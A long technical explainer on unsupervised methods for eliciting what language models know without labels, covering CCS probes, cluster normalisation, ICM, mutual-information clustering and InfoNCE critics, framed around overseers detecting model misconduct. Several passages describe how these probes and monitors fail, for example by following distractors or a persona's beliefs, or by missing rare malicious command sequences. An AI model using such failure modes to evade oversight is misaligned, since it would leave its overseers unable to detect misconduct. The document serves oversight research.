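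In the experiment where Alice always answers wrongly about companies, almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers on company texts, while k-means and the principal component mostly matched the correct ones. This result may not carry over to smaller models. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, and none of their CCS probes followed Alice. The first principal component classified every company text correctly, even though the accuracy of the model's own answers on those texts had fallen from 96% to 39%. The researchers suspect that a model of this size does not represent Alice's bias prominently enough for the probes to pick it up, in which case larger models would be harder to probe.

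Ordinary prompt wording can be a distractor, just as an opinion or an odd word can. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla whether answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were true or false. The label-free probes were more accurate when the prompt also told the model to read each question literally and avoid popular myths. The facts were the same with and without this instruction, and an overseer without labels would have no principled way to choose between the two prompts.

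### How a shared word survives subtraction

Taking the difference between the hidden states of a contrast pair may not cancel the effect of a random final word, even though both texts end in the same one. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model can represent combinations of features, such as whether exactly one of two features is present, along directions of their own. Changing "negative" to "positive" may therefore move the hidden state differently when the texts end in "Banana" than when they end in "Shed".

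Suppose that this change moves the state by (8,0) on average before "Banana" and by (2,0) before "Shed". Truth adds (0,1) when "positive" is right and (0,-1) when it is wrong. The pair differences are then (8,1), (8,-1), (2,1) and (2,-1), with a mean of (5,0). Subtracting the mean leaves

$$(3,1),\ (3,-1),\ (-3,1),\ (-3,-1)$$

These are the four points from the original worked example, with the random word in place of topic. The first principal component is the horizontal axis, so the method separates "Banana" from "Shed". Subtracting one mean from all the pairs removes only what their differences have in common.

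Alice's opinion creates a difference more directly. Whatever she thinks, one text in each pair agrees with her and the other disagrees, just as one is true and the other false, so no kind of averaging within a pair will cancel the difference.

### Whether further properties could single out truth

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, hoped that truth would have enough properties for a method to identify it by testing for them together. One is consistency between a statement and its negation. Others might be that "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are, and that a statement's consequences are true whenever the statement is. Such tests would rule out the animal rule, "Banana" and most of the other $2^{100}$ possibilities. As Farquhar and colleagues describe his position, only a few truth-like features would remain, and someone could list them and pick out the model's knowledge.

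Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures, superstitious people and famous people believe. A coherent set of beliefs passes every test of logical consistency even if it is false, so adding more such tests would not separate the model's own knowledge from its representation of someone else's beliefs.

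The disagreement is about how many coherent viewpoints a model represents and whether an overseer can tell them apart. If there were 1,024, the overseer could isolate one with ten questions that each halve the remaining candidates. But the overseer would have to know the answers, and nobody has reliable labels for the most important questions, those on which the model's knowledge differs from what well-informed people believe. Burns's proposal therefore works best if the model's knowledge can also be distinguished without knowing the answers, and experiments so far haven't found a way to do that.

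### Tests closer to real oversight

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on data with the problems they expect in practice. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with no further training.

| Data | Model size | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems), two solutions each | 8B | a distracting feature in the prompt or in one solution |
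| LIAR (political statements) and Civil Comments (comments on news sites) | 8B | which of two features the prompt asked for |
| GSM8K, one solution each | 8B | share of correct solutions in training, from 0% to 100% |
| Ctrl-Z (sequences of computer commands) | 8B and 70B | share of safe sequences in training: 50%, 99% or 100% |
| GSM8K mixed with political opinions | 70B | whether a question has an objective answer |

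The label-free probes were CCS and the first principal component of the pair differences. The researchers also tested bootstrapped few-shot prompting, a label-free method in which the model labels some examples, those labels go into the next prompt as if they were correct, and the process repeats. The baselines were direct questioning, prompts with randomly labelled examples, and random probes. Prompts with correctly labelled examples and probes trained with labels served as upper limits for comparison. The researchers also trained an "easy-to-hard" probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would carry over to harder tasks.

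In the first GSM8K test, the model had to identify which of two solutions was correct. Canavan and colleagues added one of three features to a randomly chosen solution. Saying that a professor had reached the same answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and changing the tense left most within 2. The researchers think the professor's view is more prominent in the model, but they infer this from the size of the drop and haven't measured prominence independently.

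The texts in LIAR and Civil Comments already vary in more than one respect, so they needed no artificial additions. On LIAR, every method's predictions matched political leaning better than factual accuracy when the prompt was about political leaning. When the prompt was about factual accuracy, every method except ensembles of principal components still matched political leaning better. On Civil Comments, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this. So naming the wanted category in the prompt was usually not enough to make a method find it.

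**Imbalanced training data.** When misconduct is rare, most training examples have the same right answer, so subtracting the mean of each side should also remove the effect of truth. The second GSM8K test only partly confirmed this. CCS and the principal component did much worse after training on correct solutions alone, but did as well as with balanced data, or better, after training on incorrect solutions alone. Subtracting a mean removes only the average effect of truth, so some of it could remain if the effect is stronger for some wrong solutions than for others. That wouldn't explain why training only on correct solutions and training only on incorrect ones gave such different results.

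The Ctrl-Z test was more realistic. Each example was a sequence of ten commands written mostly by GPT-4o mini, which was either doing an assigned task or trying to download and run a dummy malware file. The score was the chance that a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those sequences, scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data.

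Scores were low even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to distracting features such as answer length. The dataset also contains a shortcut, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that perfectly recognised the weaker model's style but could not recognise malware would score $0.58+\tfrac12(0.42)=0.79$. Even the better scores may therefore overstate how well the methods detect malicious intent.

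**Questions without an objective answer.** The last test mixed maths solutions with claims such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental liberty. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and intermediate ones to the opinions. If $G$ is the set of scores for maths and $P$ the set for politics, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, the researchers measured relative confidence as

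$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

Relative confidence approaches 1 if the political scores all lie close to the average maths score, and equals 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods scored above 0.8 at ranking correct maths solutions over incorrect ones, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6. If the two means are equal, a relative confidence of 0.6 means the political scores are still 82% as spread out as the maths scores.

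The methods failed in different ways. CCS had learned to tell maths from politics, the most obvious difference in the mixed data. The researchers acknowledge that this difference is unrealistically large. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for the opinions, gave the opinions scores near 0.5, so the hidden states did contain the information needed to do this.

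### Normalising within clusters

If a distractor shifts some pairs differently from others, one remedy is to subtract a separate mean for each kind of pair. Laurito and colleagues do this with a method they call cluster normalisation. They average the two states in each pair and group the averages with HDBSCAN. Within each group, they subtract the mean of the "Yes" states and the mean of the "No" states, and divide by the standard deviations. In the numerical example, this would subtract (8,0) from the "Banana" differences and (2,0) from the "Shed" differences. Only (0,1) and (0,-1) would remain, so the first principal component would be the truth direction.

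They tested the method on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Distractor | Probe | One mean for all pairs | Separate means | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random last word | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random last word | First component of differences | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | First component of differences | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The improvement is large in three of the four rows. Results for five other models were broadly similar, but on Phi-2, which may be less capable, cluster normalisation lowered accuracy in the test with Alice's opinion. Cluster normalisation also made almost no difference when the researchers varied the wording of prompts about common misconceptions. Without it, CCS scored 66% with the default prompt and 76% with the prompt that introduced a careful professor. With it, the scores were 65% and 76%.

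The method assumes that the average of a pair carries no information about which answer is right. If the average does carry that information, the groups may follow the answer, and the subtraction will then remove the feature the overseer wants. In the numerical example, grouping the centred differences by truth gives means of (0,1) and (0,-1). Subtracting those leaves (3,0) and (-3,0), so only the random word remains. Laurito and colleagues report that the assumption seems to hold in practice but say it needs more investigation. It might fail for the film reviews because both texts in a pair contain the same review, so a model could easily represent the review's sentiment, which is the right answer, in both states.

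Small groups carry a similar risk. The researchers allowed groups as small as five pairs. If the two answers are equally common and the grouping doesn't depend on them, all five pairs in a group will have the same answer one time in 16, and subtracting their mean will then remove most of their information about truth.

Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal component when Canavan and colleagues tried it on GSM8K with the professor's opinion added. One possible reason is that the professor gives a different number for each problem, so the pair averages may not form separate groups for the two solutions the professor could favour. The random words and Alice's verdicts took only two values each, which makes clustering much easier.

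### Ensembles and labels from easier tasks

The desired feature may not be the most prominent one, so Canavan and colleagues combined many directions into one score. They built each ensemble from 128 or 256 directions, which were either random probes or the leading principal components. Because each direction can point either way, they needed a rule for combining them. In the label-free version, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples.

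Under this rule, a majority of the probes may still follow the same prominent feature, because a random probe's output depends most on whatever varies most in the hidden states. Rescaling the probes so that each had the same variance, a possible fix, lowered accuracy in the test with the professor's opinion.

A second version weighted each probe by how well it ranked the labelled number comparisons. The weights rose steeply with performance, so a probe that scored 0.9 on this easy task got about 20 times the weight of one that scored 0.6. The researchers also trained a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss for the hard task and an ordinary labelled loss for the easy one. They hoped the easy labels would exclude irrelevant features and the unlabelled data would adapt the probe to the new task.

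None of these methods worked reliably. Ensembles of principal components avoided the political distractor in LIAR but not the toxicity distractor in Civil Comments. In the larger model, the probe trained only on number comparisons was the best detector of malicious commands when bad examples were rare. Yet on LIAR, even this probe matched political leaning better than accuracy. Easy labels seem most useful when the unlabelled data are badly imbalanced, but they don't guarantee that the probe has learned truth in a form that carries over to other tasks.

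### Searching for labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) works through a model's outputs instead of its hidden states. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others. For labels $y_i$ on examples $x_i$, the score is

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P\left(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\right)-I$$

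where $I$ counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The probability comes from showing the model the other labelled examples and asking for the missing label.

This score addresses the gap shown by the arbitrary-feature theorem because it links the answers to different questions. Labels that follow the animal rule would be consistent within each question, but a model asked whether claims are true would have difficulty predicting them from the other examples. The score can also determine which group of claims to label true, since "True" and "False" already have meanings for the model. For example, the model would be more likely to label "honesty is more harmless than lying" true than false.

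There are too many possible labellings to try, so the algorithm searches step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score. It keeps the change if $U$ rises, and if $U$ falls by $|\Delta|$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-|\Delta|/T}$, where $T$ decreases over time. Accepting some changes that lower $U$ early on lets the search escape a poor start. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, the final accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

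Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with CCS.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuned on human or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca, the more helpful and harmless response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

For Alpaca, the labels in the last column came from individual crowdworkers, whose judgements are noisy. The researchers reported CCS's best layer and its better direction, which favours CCS. But the comparison also favours ICM, because fine-tuning can change the whole model, while a linear probe leaves it unchanged. ICM's ten-point lead over CCS on GSM8K therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of mutual predictability.

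The contradiction count matters more on some tasks than others. Without it, TruthfulQA accuracy fell only slightly, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The researchers also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels that they made by randomly corrupting the correct ones. Models shown ICM's labels did better, which suggests that its mistakes follow the model's own understanding of the task. That makes the labels easy to learn from, but also means the mistakes may be systematic.

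To find ICM's limits, Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun. They gave Llama 70B pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun" and asked which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model had no basis for connecting quality with the sun, and the unlabelled examples could not reveal the researchers' made-up preference. ICM could also fail to find an overseer's definition of misconduct if it differs from the concepts the model already has.

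ICM can also fail when the model connects the question too strongly with something else. Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM on the political claims. They used bootstrapped prompting instead, because it takes less computation and earlier work had found that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy. Bootstrapped prompting labelled every liberal answer as correct. Those labels contradict none of ICM's logical rules, and a model that recognises political leaning could easily predict each label from the others, so ICM would presumably give them a high score.

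## Learning categories by contrast and by shared information

ICM looks for labels that a model can predict from one another. A related approach looks for groups that carry as much information as possible about the hidden states themselves. If $X$ is a randomly chosen state and $C$ is its group, the aim is to maximise their mutual information,

$$I(X;C)=H(C)-H(C\mid X)$$

$H(C)$ is the entropy of the group sizes, which is highest when the groups are equally large. $H(C\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about a state's group when the state is known, and it is zero when a classifier assigns every state with full confidence. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (Ohl, Mattei and Precioso, 2025) traces the objective to a 1992 paper by Bridle and colleagues, who called the two parts fairness and firmness.

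### Why information alone does not choose a partition

Suppose a classifier divides the four states from the worked example into two pairs with full confidence. Then $H(C)=\ln 2$ and $H(C\mid X)=0$, so the score is 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms), which is the maximum for a two-way split. The classifier can split the states by topic, by truth, or diagonally, with true sport and false cookery on one side, and all three splits get this score. For 100 states, there are over $10^{28}$ even splits, and they all get the maximum score.

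Different groupings can get the same score because the formula for mutual information contains no distances between samples. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (2022) reports that maximising it can therefore produce equal-sized groups regardless of how close the samples are. Ohl and colleagues tested this on points from three round clouds. When the method could assign each point freely, it returned balanced groups unrelated to the clouds. It found the clouds after the researchers switched to a measure of dependence that takes distance into account.

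The preference for balance is a particular problem for an overseer looking for rare behaviour. If 1% of states involve misconduct, a perfect misconduct detector scores 0.056 nats, while an arbitrary even split scores 0.69. More data doesn't help. *Demystifying Information-Theoretic Clustering* (2013) points out that as a dataset grows, a smaller share of its points lies near any boundary, so $H(C\mid X)$ becomes about the same for every partition and the result depends on balance. Earlier successes with the objective came mostly from small datasets whose true groups were nearly balanced.

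The objective also favors confident assignments. Geiger and Amjad (2016), in *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information*, prove that for several objectives of this kind, the best solution puts each item in one group with probability 1. Such assignments would be wrong for the political opinions in Canavan and colleagues' last test.

One remedy is regularised information maximisation, described in *Turtle shell clustering* (2026), which restricts the classifier to be linear and penalises large weights. A linear classifier cannot produce the diagonal split of the four states, because no straight line separates those two pairs. The penalty breaks the tie between the other two splits, topic and truth. If the weight vector has length 1, a classifier along the topic axis gives each state a probability of 0.95 for its group, and the mutual information is 0.50 nats. Along the truth axis, the probability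 is only 0.73 and the mutual information 0.11 nats. The method therefore splits by topic. Because the penalty reintroduces the dependence on scale that k-means has, stretching the truth axis fourfold would make the method split by truth instead.

Another remedy is to require that an item stay in the same group after a small change. Ohl and colleagues describe how researchers first used tiny perturbations, and later larger changes such as cropping or rotating an image. Each type of change sets a rule about which items belong together, and contrastive objectives build on such rules.

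### How InfoNCE works

InfoNCE is a widely used contrastive objective. It starts from positive pairs, such as two crops of one photograph or two sentences from one document. As *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) explains, training then becomes a classification problem with $N$ options. Given one member of a pair, the network has to pick out its true partner from $N$ candidates. The other $N-1$ candidates, the negatives, are independent random draws. If $x$ is the given item, $y_1$ its partner and $y_2,\dots,y_N$ the negatives, the loss is

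$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{e^{f(x,y_1)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{f(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the critic, which scores how well two items match. A critic that gives all $N$ candidates the same score assigns the true partner a probability of $1/N$, so the loss at chance level is $\ln N$, or 2.77 with 16 candidates. A loss of 0.5 means the probability on the true partner is typically about $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%.

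The loss also limits how little information the members of a pair can share. Do, Tran and Venkatesh (2021), in *Clustering by Maximizing Mutual Information Across Views*, give the bound as

$$I(X;Y)\ \geq\ \ln N-L$$

To see where this comes from, move $\ln N$ inside the logarithm. The right-hand side becomes the average of

$$\ln\frac{e^{f(x,y_1)}}{\tfrac1N\sum_i e^{f(x,y_i)}}$$

With the best possible critic, $e^{f(x,y)}$ is proportional to the ratio of how often $y$ occurs as a partner of $x$ to how often it occurs in general. With many candidates, the fraction then approaches this ratio for the true pair, and the average logarithm of the ratio is the mutual information. A worse critic gives a lower value. The loss can't be negative, so the bound never exceeds $\ln N$. An experiment with 16 candidates therefore can't demonstrate more than 2.77 nats of shared information.

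InfoNCE normally produces vectors, which someone still has to cluster. Do and colleagues obtained groups of images directly by applying the loss to each image's vector of group probabilities. They added a term that rewards a high $H(C)$, because otherwise all the images could end up in one group. Their positive pairs were copies of one image altered by random crops, reflections and colour changes. Someone had to decide that these changes don't matter, which is sensible for recognising dogs, but the colour changes would be unsuitable for sorting images by colour.

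### How the pairs determine the groups

Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding InfoNCE*, worked out how the choice of positive pairs affects which items end up together. In their analysis, each pair begins with a source, such as an original image, and random changes turn it into two views. A transition matrix $A$ records how often each source produces each view. If source $k$ has probability $P_k$, views $i$ and $j$ form a positive pair with probability

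$$c_1=\sum_k P_kA_{ki}A_{kj}$$

and they would meet by chance with probability

$$c_2=\Big(\sum_k P_kA_{ki}\Big)\Big(\sum_k P_kA_{kj}\Big)$$

In a simplified contrastive loss, training pulls two views $i$ and $j$ together if $c_1$ is larger than $c_2$ and pushes them apart if $c_1$ is smaller. For InfoNCE with $n$ candidates, the network's probability of a match between $i$ and $j$ moves towards $c_1/(c_1+(n-1)c_2)$, which rises with the ratio of $c_1$ to $c_2$.

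The researchers tested the prediction on artificial data with three kinds of source and three kinds of view. Source 1 produced views 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For source 2 the probabilities were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and for source 3 they were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With equally common sources, the formulas give these values for view 1:

| Views | Probability as a positive pair | Probability by chance | Ratio |
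|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 1.22 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.87 |

So view 1 should cluster with itself and lie farther from view 3 than from view 2. After training, the measured probabilities were within 6% of the predicted ones and in the same order.

The same calculation works for the four-state example. Suppose someone forms each positive pair by drawing two states at random from those with the same truth value. Two true states then have a ratio of 2 whether or not they share a topic, and a true and a false state have a ratio of 0. The states group by truth however long the topic axis is, provided the network can distinguish true states from false ones. Pairing by topic would group them by topic just as reliably. Contrastive training can therefore ignore the most prominent feature, unlike k-means and the label-free truth probes,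 but only because the pairs are already chosen using the category to be found.

This recovers the categories an overseer wants only if the members of a positive pair nearly always belong to the same category and the pairs connect the different parts of each category. If no pair links true statements about sport with true statements about cooking, $c_1$ is zero between them and training pushes them apart. Cheng and colleagues also assume that the process that creates the pairs stays the same during training, that positives and negatives are drawn independently, and that the data are unlimited. Real training only approximates these conditions.

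### Shortcuts

Members of a positive pair usually share more than the property the designer intended, and InfoNCE rewards any feature that distinguishes positives from negatives. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) proposes this as the explanation for position bias in document search systems. If the relevant passage usually comes near the start of a document in the training data, a system can learn to match on position as well as content. If this explanation is correct, reversing the correlation should reverse the bias, and balancing the positions should remove it.

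Hidden states offer especially easy shortcuts, as an experiment published in October 2026 shows. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, split a 125-million-parameter language model into two blocks and trained each with its own loss. In one test, they used InfoNCE to train the lower block to match its hidden states with its own states later in the same text. They hoped this would make the block represent what was coming next.

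The negatives in their first attempt came from other positions in the same text. Texts were 4,096 tokens long, so the loss at chance was about $\ln 4096\approx8.3$. The hidden states of a language model carry each token's position, and the block brought the loss as low as 0.09 by learning to encode position and little else. When the researchers stopped the run, the complete model's next-token loss was stuck at about 7.25, compared with about 2.9 for models whose lower block had trained on next-token prediction.

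The researchers then took the negatives from the same position in other texts, so that position alone could not give a loss below $\ln B\approx2.8$, where $B$ is the number of texts in a batch (about 16). They also added an ordinary next-token loss to keep the block from collapsing. The InfoNCE loss still fell to about 0.5. By the bound, the paired states shared at least

$$2.8-0.5=2.3\ \text{nats}$$

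of information, enough to reduce ten equally likely candidates to one. Moon and colleagues attribute this to a coarse fingerprint of the document that each state came from. Picking the candidate from the right document solves the task without any knowledge of what comes next, so none of the 2.3 nats has to be of the intended kind. The bound measures how much information the pairs share and is silent about its content.

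The shortcut also damaged the model. Splitting it into two blocks raised its next-token loss by 0.028 nats when the lower block trained on next-token prediction alone, and by 0.154 nats when InfoNCE was added. The researchers used one seed, but they estimated that the loss varies by about 0.0025 nats between runs. They were studying how to train models in separate parts, and didn't try to find categories. But an overseer who formed positive pairs from the same conversation would face the same problem, and might get groups that reflect the user's writing style or the prompt's format.

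Choosing better negatives may not be enough. Position remains a shortcut when the negatives come from the same text, and document identity remains one when they come from the same position. Mixing the two kinds would not solve the problem, because position and document together identify the true partner exactly. Moon and colleagues think some scheme might suppress both signals at once, but they leave its design to others.

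### Are positive pairs labels?

Pairing texts that express the same content in different forms can rule out many shortcuts. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) trained models on text in several encodings, which the models tended to learn separately, making them less accurate. Adding an InfoNCE loss that paired the middle-layer states of the same text in two encodings removed about 83% of the extra loss with six encodings and about 26% with four, but made no measurable difference with two. The pairing helped with four and six encodings because the researchers knew which texts matched.

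Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same idea to look for features of mathematical reasoning that don't depend on language. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solved school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The researchers trained two sparse autoencoders at each selected layer. One only reconstructed the hidden states, while the other also had an InfoNCE loss, in which two states formed a positive pair if they came from the same problem, whatever their language or position in the solution.

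Across 78 layers in the five models, the contrastive autoencoder almost always made the active entries more similar between languages. To test whether the shared entries did the same job in each language, the researchers replaced their values in one language with the values from another and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. A smaller change per shared entry was better. By this measure, the contrastive autoencoder did better at all 25 layers of the two Qwen models, 7 of 17 layers of Llama-3.2-3B and none of the 16 layers of Gemma-3-4B.

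| Entries already shared without InfoNCE | Layers | Layers where InfoNCE helped |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 15% | 37 | about half |
| 15% to 60% | 24 | 83% |
| More than 60% | 17 | 6% |

Making the entries look alike therefore did not guarantee that the model used them in the same way. The objective mainly strengthened existing sharing, and it made results worse where most entries were already shared.

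The positive pairs here come close to being labels. The paper describes each state as "labeled" with the ID of its problem, and replacing that ID with "true" or "false" would turn the same loss into ordinary training with labels. Problem IDs come with the dataset, so nobody has to judge the states and risk misjudging them. But the IDs still determine which states belong together as firmly as human labels would. The researchers also kept only the problems that a model had solved correctly in all six languages, which required an answer key and left between 60 and 202 of the 250 problems.

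Even with these pairs, it is unclear what the shared entries represent. The numbers in a maths problem are the same in every language, so an entry could satisfy the objective by tracking a particular number. Swapping in values from a different problem usually disturbed the model more than swapping in values from the same problem, which indicates that the entries carry information about the problem. However, entries that recorded only the problem's numbers would produce the same result.

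An overseer interested in truth needs pairs that share a truth value and little else, and these are hard to find. Paraphrases are easy to collect without labels and have the same truth value, but they also have the same topic. In the four-state example, pairing each statement with its own paraphrases would produce one group per statement, leaving the two true statements in separate groups. Pairing true statements about unrelated topics would solve this, but someone would first have to know which statements are true.

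### Recovering concepts under extra assumptions

Objectives that use no pairs at all face a more basic obstacle, which researchers call non-identifiability. Suppose the hidden states are a linear mixture $h=Wz$ of some underlying concepts $z$. For any rotation $R$, it is equally true that

$$h=(WR^{-1})(Rz)$$

so the rotated concepts $Rz$ explain the data exactly as well. If the concepts follow a round Gaussian distribution, the rotated ones do too, and no amount of data can reveal which set is the real one. Additional assumptions can break the tie, such as the sparsity conditions in Zhang and colleagues' theorem about dictionaries. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, prove that concepts are recoverable if the data are diverse enough. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) relies instead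 on how concepts influence one another within a moment and over time.

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's behaviour to choose between categorisations that are otherwise equally good. Its running example is a model that reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model usually answers "yes" for high-paid occupations and "no" for low-paid ones. For middle-paid occupations, it answers "yes" more often for men than for women. Clustering the probabilities of "yes" gives four classes of behaviour: high-paid, middle-paid men, middle-paid women and low-paid. The task is to discover from the hidden states that two concepts, occupation and gender, produce these classes.

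The method assumes that the concepts $z$ determine behaviour in a simple way, with the probability of class $c$ proportional to $e^{w_c\cdot z}$. It also assumes that for each concept, some pair of classes differs in that concept alone. For example, changing gender alone would move some middle-paid men into the middle-paid women's class, while no change of occupation would.

Each assumption leads to a part of the training objective. A small encoder $\tau$ compresses the model's final-layer state $g(x)$ into as many numbers as there are supposed to be concepts, and training requires these numbers to predict the class of behaviour. By Goyal and colleagues' first theorem, this recovers the concepts except for an unknown linear mixing and a shift. To undo the mixing, a contrastive term looks for examples $x_k$ and $x_l$ from two classes that minimise

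$$\left\|\tau(g(x_l))-\tau(g(x_k))-\delta_{kl}\right\|^2$$

where $\delta_{kl}$ is a learned vector with only one non-zero entry. Together, these vectors must cover every dimension. If the encoder had rotated the two concepts by 45 degrees, a change in gender alone would appear as (0.71, 0.71) instead of (1, 0), and no vector with a single non-zero entry could match it. The second theorem states that under both assumptions, only the order and scale of the concepts remain unknown.

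To test the method, the researchers used real biographies with known occupations and genders and simulated the four classes of behaviour. They measured disentanglement, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when each learned number reflects at most one concept.

| Model supplying the hidden states | Reconstruction and prediction only | With the contrastive term |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.18 | 0.91 |
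| Qwen-7B | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.86 |

The encoders without the contrastive term still held most of the information about occupation and gender, but mixed the two together. For comparison, the researchers tried existing sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and picked the two entries that best predicted the behaviour. These entries scored at most 0.49 for disentanglement at any layer. The maximum rose to 0.76 when the researchers used the concept labels to choose the best entry for each concept. The comparison isn't quite even, because those autoencoders were trained only to reconstruct hidden states, while the new method was trained on the behaviour itself.

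The researchers built the simulated behaviour to satisfy the method's assumptions, so these results show that the method works when those assumptions hold. It is hard to check whether they hold for a real model. In a case study of refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, nobody knew the true concepts. The researchers divided prompts into three classes by the model's probability of refusing, trained the encoder to produce two numbers, and plotted the result. Harmful prompts, harmless prompts and prompts that only sounded harmful formed separate clusters, although the method wasn't given these categories. The clusters also lined up with the two axes, which the researchers interpreted as harmfulness and topic. This alignment is weaker evidence that the model has two such concepts than it appears, because the contrastive term rewards differences along a single axis whether or not the model has them.

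The method needs no concept labels, but the user has to choose a behaviour, divide it into classes and say how many concepts to look for. An overseer who already suspects that a model refuses too often could use it to investigate why, but not to discover a kind of behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

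## How the choice of critic changes the result

The same positive pairs and the same InfoNCE loss can produce different categories when the critic, the function that scores how well two items match, is different. Some critics can't represent the matches in the pairs. Others represent them well but don't describe each item separately, so there is nothing to read an item's category from.

### What the ideal critic computes

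With unlimited data and no restriction on the critic, the loss is lowest when the critic computes

$$f^*(x,y)=\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+c(x)$$

The fraction is the same ratio of paired to chance frequency that determines which items InfoNCE pulls together. The term $c(x)$ can be any function of $x$, because it adds the same amount to the score of every candidate for $x$, which doesn't change the probabilities that the softmax in the loss computes from those scores.

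Suppose there are two equally common categories, A and B, and the members of a positive pair always belong to the same one. The ratio is then 2 within a category and 0 between categories, as it was for the pairs formed by truth value in the four-state example. The ideal scores are therefore $\ln 2\approx0.69$ for a match and minus infinity for a mismatch.

### The main kinds of critic

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, write critics in the general form $f(g(x),h(y))$. The functions $g$ and $h$ encode the two items separately, and $f$ combines the encodings into a score. The usual critics differ in whether most of the computation happens in the encoders or in $f$.

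| Critic | Score | What it can represent | What it leaves for a single item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | $x^\top Wy$ | products of linear features | linear projections, read from $W$ |
| Separable | $g(x)\cdot h(y)$ | any pattern of matches, given enough dimensions | a vector |
| Concatenated, or joint | $F([x,y])$ | any pattern, given a large enough network | nothing |
| Hybrid | $F([g(x),h(y)])$ | any pattern that the encodings preserve | a vector, though reading it may require $F$ |
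| Log of dot product | $\ln(q_x\cdot q_y)$ | matches that depend on sharing a category | category probabilities |

In the worked example, a bilinear critic can group the four states by truth value. If the only non-zero entry of $W$ multiplies the two truth coordinates, the score is 1 for a pair of states with the same truth value and -1 for any other pair, whatever their topics. But no $W$ can represent the diagonal grouping, which puts true sport with false cookery. That grouping requires (3,1) to match both itself and (-3,-1), and reversing the sign of one state always reverses the sign of a bilinear score. A separable critic can represent the diagonal grouping if its encoder multiplies each state's two coordinates together, which gives 3 for one group and -3 for the other.

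A concatenated critic takes both items together and returns one number. An overseer could still score every pair of items and cluster the table of scores, but this would take as much computation as hierarchical clustering.

Researchers may train an encoder with a dot-product critic and then take features from a layer below the one the critic uses, as Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) note in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. The layers above those features are then part of a separable critic.

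### When the scores are bounded

Do and colleagues introduced the log-of-dot-product critic for clustering images. It takes the logarithm of $q_x\cdot q_y$, where $q_x$ and $q_y$ are two images' vectors of category probabilities. This dot product is the probability that the two images belong to the same category if we draw each one's category independently from its vector. The researchers take the logarithm because the ideal critic is the logarithm of a probability ratio, which they approximate with the dot product.

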